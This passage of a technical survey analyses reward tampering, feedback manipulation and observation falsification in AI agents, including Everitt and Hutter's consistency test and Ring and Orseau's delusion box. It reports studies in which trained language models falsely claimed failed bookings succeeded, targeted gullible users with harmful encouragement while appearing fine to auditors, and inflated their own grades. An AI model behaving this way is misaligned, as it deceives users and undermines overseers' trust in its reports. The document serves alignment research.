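The dynamic function went wrong in the example because the planner knew something that the predictor did not: the supervisor would say "paperclips" in any case. Everitt and Hutter's integrated Bayesian predictor closes this gap by getting rid of the separate predictor. The agent's own beliefs P supply the rating:

RP(h | d) = Σ P(R | h, d) R(h), summed over the candidate reward functions R.

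The robot now uses the same beliefs to predict the answer and to interpret it. If it is certain that it will hear "paperclips", it learns nothing from hearing it. It values the leading question at 3 and the neutral one at 5.8, so it asks the neutral one.

The general proof is short. Under a policy π, the agent's expected rating is

Σ P(h, d | π) P(R | h, d, π) R(h), summed over h, d and R.

The two probabilities multiply to P(h, d, R | π), and summing over d leaves

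Σ P(h, R | π) R(h), summed over h and R.

The data no longer appear in the formula. P(h, R | π) equals P(R | π) × P(h | R, π). For two policies that differ only in their data, the second factor is the same by assumption. The first is also the same if the policy doesn't affect which reward function is the true one. In that case, the agent values the two policies equally and has no direct incentive to influence the data.

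Everitt and Hutter concede that full Bayesian reasoning is often computationally intractable and that engineers find it convenient to build systems from separate components. For such systems, they offer a test on the predictor's expected beliefs as an alternative.

Indirect incentives can remain under the integrated design. The robot that saves time by asking the leading question still prefers it by 6 to 5.8, even though it knows the answer is worthless. A subtler problem arises when the data are already corrupt. If the only data are reward numbers, the hypothesis that a state is truly excellent and the hypothesis that it corrupts the numbers can predict the same readings. An agent with the wrong prior may settle on the first hypothesis and keep returning to the state, even though it updates correctly at every step and isn't trying to deceive itself. Everitt and Hutter leave open how rich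 the data must be to guarantee that such an agent learns the right function.

### When the answer creates the preference

Everitt and Hutter support the integrated design by arguing that a Bayesian agent cannot set out to push its own beliefs towards a conclusion chosen in advance. Their proof assumes that the policy has no effect on which reward function is true, and that assumption needs checking.

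Suppose the supervisor has no preference yet and will come to want whatever he or she says. A neutral question would make the supervisor a pencil person with probability 0.7 and a paperclip person with probability 0.3. The leading question would certainly make the supervisor a paperclip person. The integrated robot takes all this into account and values the leading question at 10. That value is correct, since the supervisor really will want paperclips by the time the batch is ready.

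The robot still obeys conservation of expected evidence. Once it has chosen an action a, its posterior probability for a hypothesis x must average out to P(x | a). But the rule allows P(x | a) to differ between actions. If x is "paperclips are the right product", its probability is 0.3 given the neutral question and 1 given the leading one, so the robot chooses between these probabilities when it chooses the question.

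*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formalizes situations like this. A Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential decisions, has a single fixed reward function. The paper replaces that function with a family of reward functions R_θ, where θ represents the person's current preferences, which the AI system can influence. The same event can then score well under one value of θ and badly under another, so someone has to decide whether to judge it by the person's earlier or later preferences. The paper argues that existing alignment techniques may systematically reward questionable kinds of influence in these settings.

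Armstrong and colleagues give the most precise account of which learning processes are safe from this problem. They describe a learning process by the probability P(R | h) that it assigns to each reward function R after a complete history h. The process is *uninfluenceable* if some rule η determines the probabilities of the reward functions from the environment μ alone, so that

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h), summed over μ.

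The agent's history then matters only as evidence about which environment it is in. The weaker property is *unriggable*, which means that the expected result of the learning,

Σ P(h | π) P(R | h) R, summed over h and R,

is the same for every policy π, and remains so from any point in the history onwards. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the converse can fail.

In their example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. The process is uninfluenceable if the parents are certain to agree, and riggable if the child knows which parent will say "banker" and which will say "doctor". If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the child has an even chance of hearing "banker" whichever parent they ask, so the process is unriggable.

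The child's learning process is still influenceable. Consider the world in which the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who asks the mother becomes certain that banking is the true goal. If the process were uninfluenceable, banking would have to be the true goal in every world where she would say "banker", including this one. By the same reasoning, medicine would have to be the true goal in every world where the father would say "doctor", again including this one. Both cannot be true, so the goal the child learns in this world depends on which parent the child asks.

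Armstrong and colleagues measured how much reward an agent loses this way in their grid world, where the father stands closer to the child than the mother does. They compared an ordinary learner with a counterfactual one whose default policy was to go to the mother, and they treated the mother's answer as the correct goal. When the parents' answers were independent, the ordinary learner saved steps by asking the father. By its own estimate, its expected reward was 5.2, but under the mother's answer it earned only 2.45, while the counterfactual learner earned 5.0. When the mother was certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the ordinary learner walked to the mother to get an answer it could already predict, and earned 9.5. The counterfactual learner went directly to the money and earned 9.9.

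The detour to the mother illustrates a more general result. An agent with an unriggable process never chooses a policy that is certain to do worse than some alternative under every candidate reward function. Armstrong and colleagues prove that for any riggable process, some reassignment of the candidate reward functions makes the agent choose such a policy.

Dewey, who proposed the value learner, thought that it could not deliberately raise the probability of a particular utility function, provided that its probability distribution over utility functions was well behaved. His agent scores a history h by Σ P(u | h) u(h), summed over the candidate functions u, which is itself a fixed function of histories. Armstrong and colleagues write the same kind of sum for their learners and observe that nobody can tell from the resulting function whether the learning process behind it is riggable. To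 find out, a designer has to examine the learning rule itself.

A forum reply to Dewey suggests testing a design by imagining that the agent has a button that rewrites human brains, and asking whether pressing it would have positive expected utility. If it would, the design is flawed, even if the agent's only job is to label pictures. A value learner that takes its updates from people may well fail this test, because its actions can influence those people. The reply proposes that the agent forecast future updates with a model that leaves out the effects of its own actions. This model doesn't have to be accurate. Like the counterfactual reward function, the proposal has the agent plan around feedback that it doesn't actually expect to receive.

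### Evidence from people and language models

The integrated design needs people to already have preferences before anyone asks about them. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how firmly people hold the preferences used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's comparisons of the models' answers. Participants compared unfamiliar texts, and when the experimenter secretly swapped some of their choices, they failed to notice 91% of the swaps. Wu concludes that the way people are asked for a preference helps to create it. The result could also mean that people had weak preferences about these texts or forgot which one they chose, so it doesn't establish that the swaps changed what anyone wanted. But it suggests that people would be poor at noticing when a system had recorded the wrong preference.

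The usual checks on the learned reward may also miss the corruption. In a second experiment, Wu corrupted increasing shares of the training labels for models with 86 million to 2 billion parameters. The reward signal fell by half only when between one-sixth and one-third of the labels were corrupt. Over that range, the standard accuracy measure, which is how often the model picks the preferred text of a pair, hardly changed.

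People's answers can also shift while their underlying goal stays the same. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare short clips of a vehicle that earned points by collecting coins and reaching a goal. People can judge such clips by the points the vehicle collected or by the quality of its decisions, and they may prefer a different clip under each standard. Training people to apply one standard brought their answers closely into line with it. Changing only the wording of the question also had a significant effect, but only for some standards in some settings. The researchers wanted better data and did not change the scoring rule. A learning system that controlled the wording could use the same method to get more convenient data.

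Commercial chatbots already train on feedback from their own users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a system that trains a reward model on users' positive or negative reactions, then trains a language model to score well on it. The reward model plays the part of the reward predictor. In live tests, the new language model got significantly more positive feedback. The paper also reports that this training created ways to game the reward.

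In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used simulations to show how far such gaming can go. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Williams and colleagues trained the model on these ratings, collected new conversations from the updated model, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped improving. The 128,000 opening prompts covered therapy-style conversations, travel bookings, advice on risky choices and political questions.

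Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking conversations, the tool returned an error that the user couldn't see, and users tended to give poor ratings when the model admitted it. The model learned to claim the booking had gone through, or to question whether the trip was a good idea. When users asked for advice on a risky choice, it learned to leave out the drawbacks, because simulated users who went ahead had a good experience and then rated the conversation more highly. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this last set-up is unrealistic.

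In one version of the therapy conversations, only 2% of the simulated users would reward harmful encouragement, and those users' background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model also learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users while giving the others appropriate advice. An auditor who sampled conversations at random would mostly see the appropriate advice.

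This model was closer to a reward maximiser than to a value learner, since it trained directly on ratings and had no beliefs about what users wanted. It also found its tactics through random variation, without having to plan them. The experiment therefore leaves open whether an integrated Bayesian agent would behave better. But it shows that a system can learn to shape its own feedback through ordinary conversation alone, and Everitt and Hutter's analysis suggests that adding a reward predictor would not be enough to prevent this. They note that an agent trained without an explicit model of the world in effect optimises something close to the dynamic reward function, under which the robot asks its leading question.

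Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing ordinary safety data into training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, although it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but in some cases the trained model learned subtler manipulation that the filter missed.

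## Altering the reward signal, and the consistency test against it

An agent can also corrupt the reward after the evaluator has assigned it, as the chess agent does when it fixes its sensor at 1 and loses the game. Everitt and Hutter respond by restricting which actions the agent may choose, without changing the formula it uses to value them.

### The consistency test

The agent first checks every state s that an action might lead to. The action is consistency-preserving if, in each of those states and for every reward r,

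B(r | s) = C(r | s).

The left side is the probability the agent assigns to observing r in that state. The right side is the total prior probability of the candidate utility functions that give the state a utility of r. In the losing state of the chess example, C assigns probability 2/3 to a reward of -1 and 1/3 to a reward of 1. With an intact sensor, B assigns the same probabilities. With a sensor fixed at 1, B(1 | s) = 1 rather than 1/3, so the agent is not allowed to choose an action that leads to that state.

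The consistency test needs only probabilities that a designer can query, whereas a direct ban on distorting the sensor would require reading d_s out of the agent's internal representation. The designer must still make B and C agree wherever the channel is intact, for instance by extracting C from a few trusted states.

A closely related condition is that the agent's posterior must, on average, equal its prior:

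C(u) = Σ B(r | s) C(u | s, r), summed over r,

for every candidate u and every state the action might lead to. Everitt and Hutter adapt this from the principle that Armstrong called conservation of expected ethics.

Every consistency-preserving action meets this condition, but other actions can meet it too. Suppose a supervisor can answer "pencils" or "pencils, please", and both answers are equally good evidence of wanting pencils. An action that makes the supervisor more polite changes how often each answer comes up, so it fails the consistency test, but it doesn't change the average posterior.

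The two conditions are equivalent under VRL's all-or-nothing likelihood. A candidate utility function u that assigns value r to the state s keeps a nonzero probability only if the reward is r, so its average posterior is C(u) × B(r | s) / C(r | s). This equals C(u) only if B(r | s) = C(r | s).

### Why permitted actions offer no reward for tampering

Everitt and Hutter's main result, Theorem 14, concerns an agent that picks the best action from those that pass the test. The proof starts with the VRL formula,

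V(a) = Σ B(s | a) B(r | s) C(u | s, r) u(s), summed over s, r and u.

1. Take one state s that a permitted action might lead to, and one candidate u. The part of the formula that involves the reward is Σ B(r | s) C(u | s, r), summed over r.
2. By Bayes' rule, C(u | s, r) = C(u) C(r | s, u) / C(r | s). The sum becomes Σ B(r | s) C(u) C(r | s, u) / C(r | s).
3. The action passed the test, so B(r | s) = C(r | s) and the two cancel. This leaves Σ C(u) C(r | s, u).
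4. For a given u, the likelihoods C(r | s, u) add up to 1 over all rewards. The sum is therefore C(u), which is the average-posterior condition.
5. Putting this back into the formula gives V(a) = Σ B(s | a) C(u) u(s), summed over s and u.

The observed reward no longer enters the agent's calculation. The agent values each state by its current beliefs about the utility function, and it gains nothing from corruption through any action it is allowed to take. In the chess example, it values an honest loss at -1/3 and the neutral state at 0, so it tries not to lose.

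The agent can still learn, because only the average of its possible posteriors has to match its prior.

However, the agent also has no reason to avoid a distortion that passes the test. If two permitted actions lead to the same board position and the candidate functions depend only on that position, the agent assigns both actions the same value, whatever they do to the sensor. The theorem rules out a motive for corrupting the sensor, but Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that the agent might still do so inadvertently, or that someone else might.

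### A toy world with four kinds of sensor

Everitt and Hutter checked the theorem in a small simulation with 20 states, each combining one of five inner states with one of four kinds of sensor. One sensor was intact, one reversed the sign of the reward, one always read -3 and one always read 3. Rewards were whole numbers from -3 to 3. The ten candidate utility functions were different combinations of a constant, a straight line and a sine wave, and simpler functions had higher prior probabilities. Each agent could go directly to any state.

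The reward maximiser always chose a state where the sensor read 3. The agent with the consistency test first worked out C from B, using two states with intact sensors, and then chose only among actions that passed the test. Under most parameter settings, this left it only states with intact sensors.

The simulation gave B the exact effect of every sensor, so the agent predicted the results of tampering perfectly. The simulation therefore confirms the algebra but doesn't show whether an agent with a learned model would predict well enough for the test to work. Everitt and Hutter mention that the sign-reversing sensor usually failed the test because the prior was asymmetric. With a symmetric prior, that sensor can pass.

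### Recomputing the chess example

In Example 19, Everitt and Hutter return to the chess agent and list the distortions that pass the test. They say that a sensor fixed at 0 passes whether or not the agent loses, and so does one that swaps 1 and -1. Both claims conflict with the paper's own definition at the losing state.

To check this, one needs B for a distorted sensor. Their appendix supplies it:

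B(r | s) = Σ C(u) C(i | s, u) B(r | s, i), summed over u and over the inner reward i.

In other words, start with the inner rewards that the agent considers possible, then send each one through the distortion. The agent expects an inner reward of -1 with probability 2/3 and of 1 with probability 1/3. For the losing state, this gives:

| Sensor | B(-1) | B(0) | B(1) | Passes? | Value of losing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
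| Intact | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | Yes | -1/3 |
| Fixed at 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | No | 1 |
| Fixed at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No | Undefined |
| Swaps 1 and -1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | No | 1/3 |

The corresponding values of C are 2/3, 0 and 1/3, and only the intact sensor matches them. If the sensor is fixed at 0, the agent is certain to see a reward that neither candidate allows, so it can't compute a posterior.

The swapped sensor matters more, because allowing it would defeat the purpose of the test. The agent would expect to see a 1 two times out of three and to conclude each time that losing is good. By the VRL formula, losing would be worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (-1) = 1/3. That is higher than the value of the neutral state, so the agent would swap the signals and lose on purpose. Everitt and Hutter give the value as -1/3, but they get this by applying Theorem 14 to an action the theorem doesn't cover.

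The paper's assumptions fix B only for intact sensors, so one could choose a B that lets the swap pass the test. But an agent with that B would be wrong about what the swap does. If the agent predicts the swap's effect correctly, the test works better than the example suggests.

Both distortions pass in the neutral state, where every candidate predicts a reward of 0 and both sensors report a 0 correctly. Of the 27 ways to map three rewards to three rewards, nine keep 0 at 0 and so pass in the neutral state, while only three pass in the losing state.

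### A reversed signal can have the right frequencies

Now suppose the agent considers u1 and u2 equally likely. In the losing state, C gives rewards of -1 and 1 a probability of 1/2 each. If the agent swaps them, B also gives each a probability of 1/2, so the swap passes the consistency test.

The true utility function is still u1, so the referee assigns -1 for the loss. The swapped sensor turns this into 1, and the agent becomes certain that losing is good. If u2 had been the true function, the agent would have become certain of u1. Either way, it learns the opposite of the truth, yet its average posterior equals its prior.

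This is possible because the test compares only how often each reward should appear. It doesn't check whether a reward of 1 appears when the state really is worth 1. Any distortion that rearranges the rewards without changing their overall probabilities will pass the test.

The problem is worst when the agent has no idea which positions are good, because it then gives all three rewards the same probability. All six ways of rearranging the rewards pass the consistency test, but only one leaves the signal undistorted.

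In his 2016 post on the limits of the average-posterior condition, Armstrong describes the same gap for an agent that learns by asking people questions. The agent can ask casually, ask emphatically or not ask at all without breaking the condition. It could also build a robot that rewires people to answer at random, or one that works out what people are about to say and rewires them to say the opposite. Both of these options also satisfy the condition when the two answers are equally likely.

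The random version has a counterpart for the chess agent, one that works with any prior. Suppose a device ignores the referee and sends -1 two times out of three and 1 the rest of the time. These are exactly the frequencies that C predicts under the original prior, so the device passes. After a loss, the agent has a one in three chance of becoming certain of the wrong utility function. (Everitt and Hutter's d_s is a fixed map, so a random device slightly extends their model, but the calculation is the same.)

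### What happens when the match is not exact

The test can also be too strict, because it requires exact agreement in every state that an action might lead to, however unlikely. Suppose that whatever the agent does, there is a one-in-a-million chance that the sensor gets stuck at 1 in a state that some candidate utility function values differently. Every action then fails the test. Everitt and Hutter assume that the agent always has at least one permitted action.

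They ask whether the requirement could hold on average over states rather than in each state. In the one-step model, their lemma that V(a) equals the expected reward suggests that it could. If the average frequencies match, the average observed reward equals the average utility under C, and the gain from corruption is again zero. This assumes that every reward the agent might see fits at least one candidate, so the agent can always update. But the looser rule allows more distortions, because an error in one state can cancel an error in another. It also doesn't fix the case of the sensor that occasionally gets stuck at 1, since nothing offsets that error.

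A designer could instead allow a small mismatch between B and C, such as up to 0.1 in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of rewards. If rewards run from -1 to 1, the agent can move a probability of 0.1 from the lowest reward to the highest, a distance of 2. Corruption can then gain the agent up to 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.

In the original chess example, that would raise the value of losing from -1/3 to about -0.13, which is still worse than the neutral state. But if the prior on u2 were 0.45, a loss without corruption would be worth -0.1, and the permitted corruption could raise it to 0.1, so the agent would lose on purpose. Everitt and Hutter leave open how sensitive their result is to approximations of this kind, and an agent that learns B and C from data will rarely get an exact match.

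The theorem also covers only one action and one reward, whereas a broken sensor may stay broken. In the neutral state, the agent can fix its sensor at 0 and pass the test, which is harmless in the one-step model. But if it then has to make another move, moving to any state where some candidate predicts a reward other than 0 will fail the test. The agent may have to remain in neutral positions, or it may have no permitted action.

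### Candidates that value the reading itself

The theorem describes an agent that maximises the expected value of its candidate functions, so it protects the designer only if those candidates are reasonable. In an appendix, Everitt and Hutter consider one that isn't:

u(s) = d_s(u′(s)).

Here u′ produces the inner reward, and the whole function gives the number that the sensor reports. An agent that maximises this function aims to make the sensor read 1. It doesn't need false evidence, because the function assigns high utility to a high reading. Observed rewards can't rule the function out, since it always matches them.

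The consistency test helps as long as some other candidate assigns the state a different value from the reading function. Suppose the agent loses with its sensor fixed at 1. The reading function and u2 both assign this state a value of 1. If they are the only candidates, C(1 | s) and B(1 | s) are both 1 and the action passes the test. Adding u1 with even a small probability brings C(1 | s) below 1, and the action fails.

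A more direct remedy is to admit only candidates that depend on the inner state. Designers would then have to separate the board from the sensor in the agent's internal representation, which is the kind of work the test was meant to make unnecessary. Everitt and Hutter therefore also consider functions that depend only slightly on the sensor. If distorting the sensor can change a function's value by at most ε, an agent maximising that function values each action within ε of its value with an intact sensor.

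One way to build such functions is to score every short stretch of the state description and add up the scores. The sensor takes up little of the description, so it should contribute little to the total. This assumes that the description is laid out roughly like the real world and that the designer values all parts of the world about equally. Everitt and Hutter are unsure whether these assumptions are plausible or whether such a construction is necessary.

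### Effort and lost information as safeguards

Everitt and Hutter expect little corruption from an agent that has no motive for it, partly because distorting a sensor usually takes deliberate effort. Rewiring a sensor would take a chess-playing agent's time away from chess, so the agent will probably leave the sensor alone unless it is rewarded for the rewiring.

This is reasonable for many physical sensors, but weaker when the distortion is a side effect of something useful. Suppose one action leads to a slightly better mix of board positions and also installs a distortion that passes the test. The agent will choose that action, because the formula has no penalty to offset the improvement. The argument for treating the observed reward as the inner reward would then fail too, because it assumes that the agent won't choose a distortion.

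Their other reason is that altering a signal can never make it more informative, a standard result in information theory called the data processing inequality. They expect the agent to prefer a better-informed posterior and therefore an unaltered signal.

The sign swap shows a limit to this argument. Swapping 1 and -1 loses no information, so anyone who knew about the swap could recover the original reward. The agent goes wrong because it interprets the swapped signal as if it were unaltered.

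The random device destroys information, but the one-step agent cannot take that into account. B and C are the same for the random device as for the intact sensor, so the agent expects to be equally well informed with either. An agent that used a single joint model, including the channel, could tell the difference.

### The test for a separate reward predictor

In their 2018 report, Everitt and Hutter extend the idea to agents that act over many steps and keep a reward predictor separate from the planner. The planner now plays the part of B and the predictor the part of C. Write P for the planner's probabilities and Q for the predictor's. A policy π passes the corruption test if, for every candidate reward function R,

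Q(R | d_past) = Σ P(h, d_future | π) Q(R | h, d_past, d_future), summed over h and d_future.

The left side is the predictor's present belief in R, and the right side is the belief in R that the planner expects the predictor to have later. If the planner and the predictor have the same beliefs, every policy passes, by the law of total expectation.

The pencil robot with the naive predictor shows how the consistency test works. If the robot asks a neutral question, the predictor will assign pencils a probability of 1 seven times out of ten and 0 the other three times. The average is 0.7, the same as the current probability, so the question passes. The leading question fails because it is certain to raise the probability of paperclips from 0.3 to 1. The robot then asks the neutral question, which is worth 5.8, because asking no question is worth only 3.

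Now suppose the robot has overheard the supervisor ordering pencils on the phone. The planner uses this information, but the predictor's data doesn't include the conversation. The planner is now certain that a neutral question will get the answer "pencils", so the expected future belief in pencils is 1, while the present belief is still 0.7, and the neutral question fails the test. The robot can only stay silent and make paperclips, which its predictor still rates slightly higher. If the supervisor is going to tell the predictor anyway, even staying silent fails, and no policy passes.

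Everitt and Hutter recognise this problem and suggest comparing the expected future belief with what the predictor would believe under a default policy. If the default is to ask the neutral question, the robot is again allowed to ask it, and the leading question still fails the test. But if the default is to ask the leading question, the neutral question fails instead. The designer has to choose the default well, as with the counterfactual reward function.

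This test is also much weaker than the condition required by the proof of the theorem that supports it. The test averages over everything that might happen, but the proof requires the predictor's average belief to stay the same within each possible course of actions and observations.

Suppose the robot tosses a coin and makes paperclips on heads and pencils on tails. If it asks a neutral question and ignores the answer, the predictor rates the paperclips at 3 on average and the pencils at 2.8, so the policy is worth 2.9. Now suppose the robot forges the answers instead. After heads, it records "paperclips" six times out of ten and "pencils" the other four. After tails, it always records "pencils". Overall, "paperclips" still comes up three times out of ten, so the forgery passes the averaged test. The predictor now rates the paperclips at 6 on average and the pencils at 4, which makes the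 policy worth 5 even though the robot makes the same products. The robot therefore has a direct incentive to forge the data.

The stricter condition excludes this forgery, because the average belief differs after heads and after tails. But it also excludes honest learning. If the robot asks a neutral question and makes whatever the supervisor requests, then in every history where it makes pencils, the answer was "pencils", so the predictor's belief in pencils is 1 instead of 0.7. The theorem's guarantee therefore comes with a condition that prevents the robot from acting on an honest answer, and loosening the condition to allow this loses the guarantee.

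Everitt and Hutter don't claim that the corruption test is clearly easier to build than an agent that uses a single set of beliefs. The planner and the predictor both still have to use Bayesian reasoning, and the test adds complexity.

### Two experiments with ordinary reward learners

Recent reward-tampering experiments have used agents that train directly on reward. These agents have no separate beliefs B and C, so the experiments don't evaluate the consistency test. They do show what can happen when a learner controls its reward and no such test restricts it.

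*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* reports what happened when language models graded their own work. The researchers trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. There were three conditions:

- In the control condition, an external measure of quality set the reward and the model gave no grade.
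- In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its answer, but the grade had no effect on the reward.
- In the "selfgrade" condition, the model's own grade was the reward.

When Llama graded its own summaries for reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while the measured quality was about 0.05. In the control condition, where the grade didn't set the reward, both were about 0.20. The average grade exceeded the average quality by about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and by 0.55 when it didn't. The 0.55 reflects ordinary overconfidence, so letting the grade set the reward accounts for the remaining 0.37 or so. The gap was much smaller for film reviews, at about 0.20, perhaps because the right answer is clearer.

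A model could inflate its grades and still do the task. Mistral got about 75% of the arithmetic right while giving itself grades that were too high. The experiment made tampering very easy, since the model only had to write a higher number. It shows that a model will learn to tamper during training when tampering is this easy, but it gives little evidence about whether a model would find a less obvious way to do it.

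Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, studied a reward with a strict upper limit. The agents had to solve small grid-world puzzles, such as picking up a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal. They got a reward for solving the puzzle, and they also had three artificial needs: to see new views, pick up objects and open doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew over time. Total need D was the sum of the squares of the three needs, and an agent got a reward whenever D fell.

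Over an episode, these rewards add up to D's starting value minus its final value. D starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 and can't fall below 0, so the agent can collect at most 0.75 this way. Metoyer then gave some agents an extra action that reset all three needs to zero. This action changes the reward function's input without making any progress in the puzzle.

The agents trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, for two million steps per run. In the key-and-door puzzle, 71 of 80 runs learned the task without the extra action, but only 2 of 80 did with it. In a second puzzle, all 20 runs without the extra action learned the task, and none of the 20 runs with it did.

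Abandoning the puzzle was a poor strategy even for maximizing the agents' own reward. After the experiments, Metoyer checked 200 layouts of the first puzzle and found that an agent could always earn at least 1.46 by resetting its needs once or twice and also solving the puzzle. The agents that had the extra action typically earned about 0.7. On a simplified grid, an ideal agent could earn at most 0.05 more by resetting its needs than by solving the puzzle without resetting them.

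The agents hadn't mastered tampering either. Their choices stayed close to random, and in two of the four settings of the first puzzle they used the reset less often than a random agent would. Metoyer concludes that they failed to learn the task. Theorem 14 is about what an ideal agent would prefer, so it doesn't address this kind of failure. A learner can do badly because a corrupting action is available, even if the best policy would hardly use it.

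The experiment also bears on the argument that tampering takes effort. In one setting of the first puzzle, Metoyer penalized the agents for each reset. A modest penalty was a good safeguard for these agents, but a very small one was not. With no penalty, 1 of 20 runs learned the task, and with a penalty of 0.01, 3 of 20 did. At 0.1, all 20 learned it, although 7 of them still used the reset at least once per episode. Metoyer had predicted that a penalty of 0.1 would not be enough.

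## Falsifying the observations that describe the world

In the VRL model, the agent scores the actual state of the world, and the reward is the only signal it can distort. A real agent has to infer that state, such as the position on the chess board, from a camera or a data feed, and it can tamper with the feed as well as the reward.

Everitt and Hutter describe several hypothetical agents that falsify their observations. A surveillance agent that earns reward for low crime short-circuits its cameras, so it never sees a crime. A factory robot puts up coloured tape in a pattern that makes its reward function register the task as done. A robot vacuum cleaner that earns reward for seeing no dirt points its sensors at the clean part of the room, which requires no damage.

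Protecting the reward channel doesn't stop these agents from falsifying their observations. In what Everitt and Hutter call simulation optimization, the agent simulates future actions and observations and scores them with its present reward function, so it gains nothing by altering the reward signal or later replacing the reward function. But the function takes only actions and observations as input, so the agent can still get a high score by arranging to receive observations that the function scores highly, even if they misrepresent the world.

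### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), model this kind of tampering by splitting the environment in two. An inner environment contains the world, and a delusion box sits between it and the agent. At each step:

1. The agent chooses an ordinary action and a program d for the box.
2. The inner environment responds to the action with an observation o.
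3. The box runs the program on this observation, and the agent receives d(o).

The program is the identity map at first, so the agent sees the world as it is. The inner environment has no access to the program, so it can't react to it. The box can alter the whole observation in the way that the self-delusion function d_s alters only the reward.

Ring and Orseau put four variants of AIXI in this environment. The agents differ only in their utility functions and in how they weight the future.

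| Agent | What gives it utility | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward contained in its latest observation | Yes, to set the reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show it has reached its goal | Yes, to produce those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next observation correctly | Yes, to produce a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out as many possible environments as it can | Not consistently |

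The reinforcement-learning agent doesn't know at first that the box exists. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and let r̄ be the average reward it could earn without using the box if it does exist. Using the box is worth at least P, because the reward is 1 if the box is real. Not using it is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 - P), even if the agent could earn the maximum reward in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box once P exceeds 1/(2 - r̄). This threshold is about 0.67 for r̄ = 0.5 and about 0.91 for r̄ = 0.9, so an agent that can earn more without the box needs to be more certain that it exists. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become this certain.

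The goal-seeking agent uses the box at a much lower P, because each step of delay halves the value of reaching its goal. Suppose reaching the goal honestly would take ten steps, but three forged observations would satisfy its utility function. Forging them is worth P/8 and honest work is worth 1/1024, so the agent uses the box if P is above 1/128.

A prediction-seeking agent makes roughly -log ρ mistakes before it settles on a hypothesis with prior probability ρ, since each mistake rules out hypotheses that hold at least half of the remaining probability. If environments with a delusion box have a total prior of 1/8 and the true environment has a prior of 1/1024, the agent needs about three mistakes to learn that there is a box and about ten to learn how the world works. It therefore finds the box first and uses it to block out the complicated world that causes its mistakes.

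The knowledge-seeking agent has the opposite preference, because it wants observations that it can't predict. It wrote the box's program itself, so it learns nothing new about the inner environment from the output. Ring and Orseau make this argument for a version of the agent that already knows the true environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. They give arguments for all four results but don't claim to have proved them as theorems.

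An agent that uses the box may still be harmful. The reinforcement-learning agent replaces only its reward and can still see everything else. If the environment can also rewrite the agent's code, the agent has to prevent this to keep its reward at 1. Ring and Orseau argue that, in a simplified case, its best policy is then the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to survive. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have more difficulty protecting themselves, because they have to give up information about threats to forge their observations.

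### Hibbard's reply

Ring and Orseau suggest building general AI as a knowledge-seeking agent, but this doesn't help a designer who wants an agent to do something other than learn. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) looks for a remedy that works for other goals. Hibbard accepts that agents will use the box if their utility depends only on observations, and proposes computing utility from a model of the world instead.

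He starts from how people seem to evaluate things. When his dogs are out of sight, he is content because he believes they are resting in the kitchen. When he watches a film, he uses the false observations on the screen to update his model of a make-believe world, not his model of the real one. He wants the dogs to be well, so he has a reason to avoid delusions about how they are. This introspection shows at most that a mind can work this way.

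The next premise is that an artificial agent can learn a model of its environment from its history h of actions and observations. Hibbard's agent chooses as its model the single program q that maximises P(h | q) ρ(q), where the prior ρ favours short programs. The history must include actions because otherwise the agent couldn't learn that some of them block its view of the world.

The agent then computes utility from the internal state z of that model:

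u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) u_q(h, z), summed over z.

Here u_q scores a state of the model, and P(z | h, q) is the probability of that state given everything the agent has done and seen. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that such a utility function must depend on the agent's entire history, because the model depends on that history.

Someone also has to define the utility function before the model exists. Hibbard proposes writing it in terms of descriptions that the agent later matches to parts of its model. For example, utility could be 1 when a particular person is healthy, and the agent would use a name, an address and some photographs to find that person in the model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps looking. Hibbard admits that this can't work if the designers know nothing about the environment, but he expects them to know enough about the physical world. This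 brings back the main difficulty of the fixed-utility agent, since someone must specify what is valuable, and must also do so in terms that will fit a model nobody has seen yet.

The last premise is that such an agent needs accurate observations to get high utility. Hibbard supports it with two examples. In the simpler one, a hidden switch keeps its position for four time steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent sees the switch through a sensor that it can override, and it gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly guesses the next position.

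With the sensor intact, the agent can be certain of three guesses out of four and has an even chance on the other, for an average of (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it overrides the sensor, it has an even chance on every guess and averages 0.5, so it leaves the sensor alone. If utility instead depended on whether the guess matched the *sensor reading*, the agent could set the reading to match each guess and always score 1.

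In Hibbard's other example, the agent must infer a variable it never observes from two that it observes. A random disturbance occurs 1% of the time, so an old estimate gradually becomes unreliable. The agent again keeps its sensors working, because it needs new observations to continue estimating the variable accurately.

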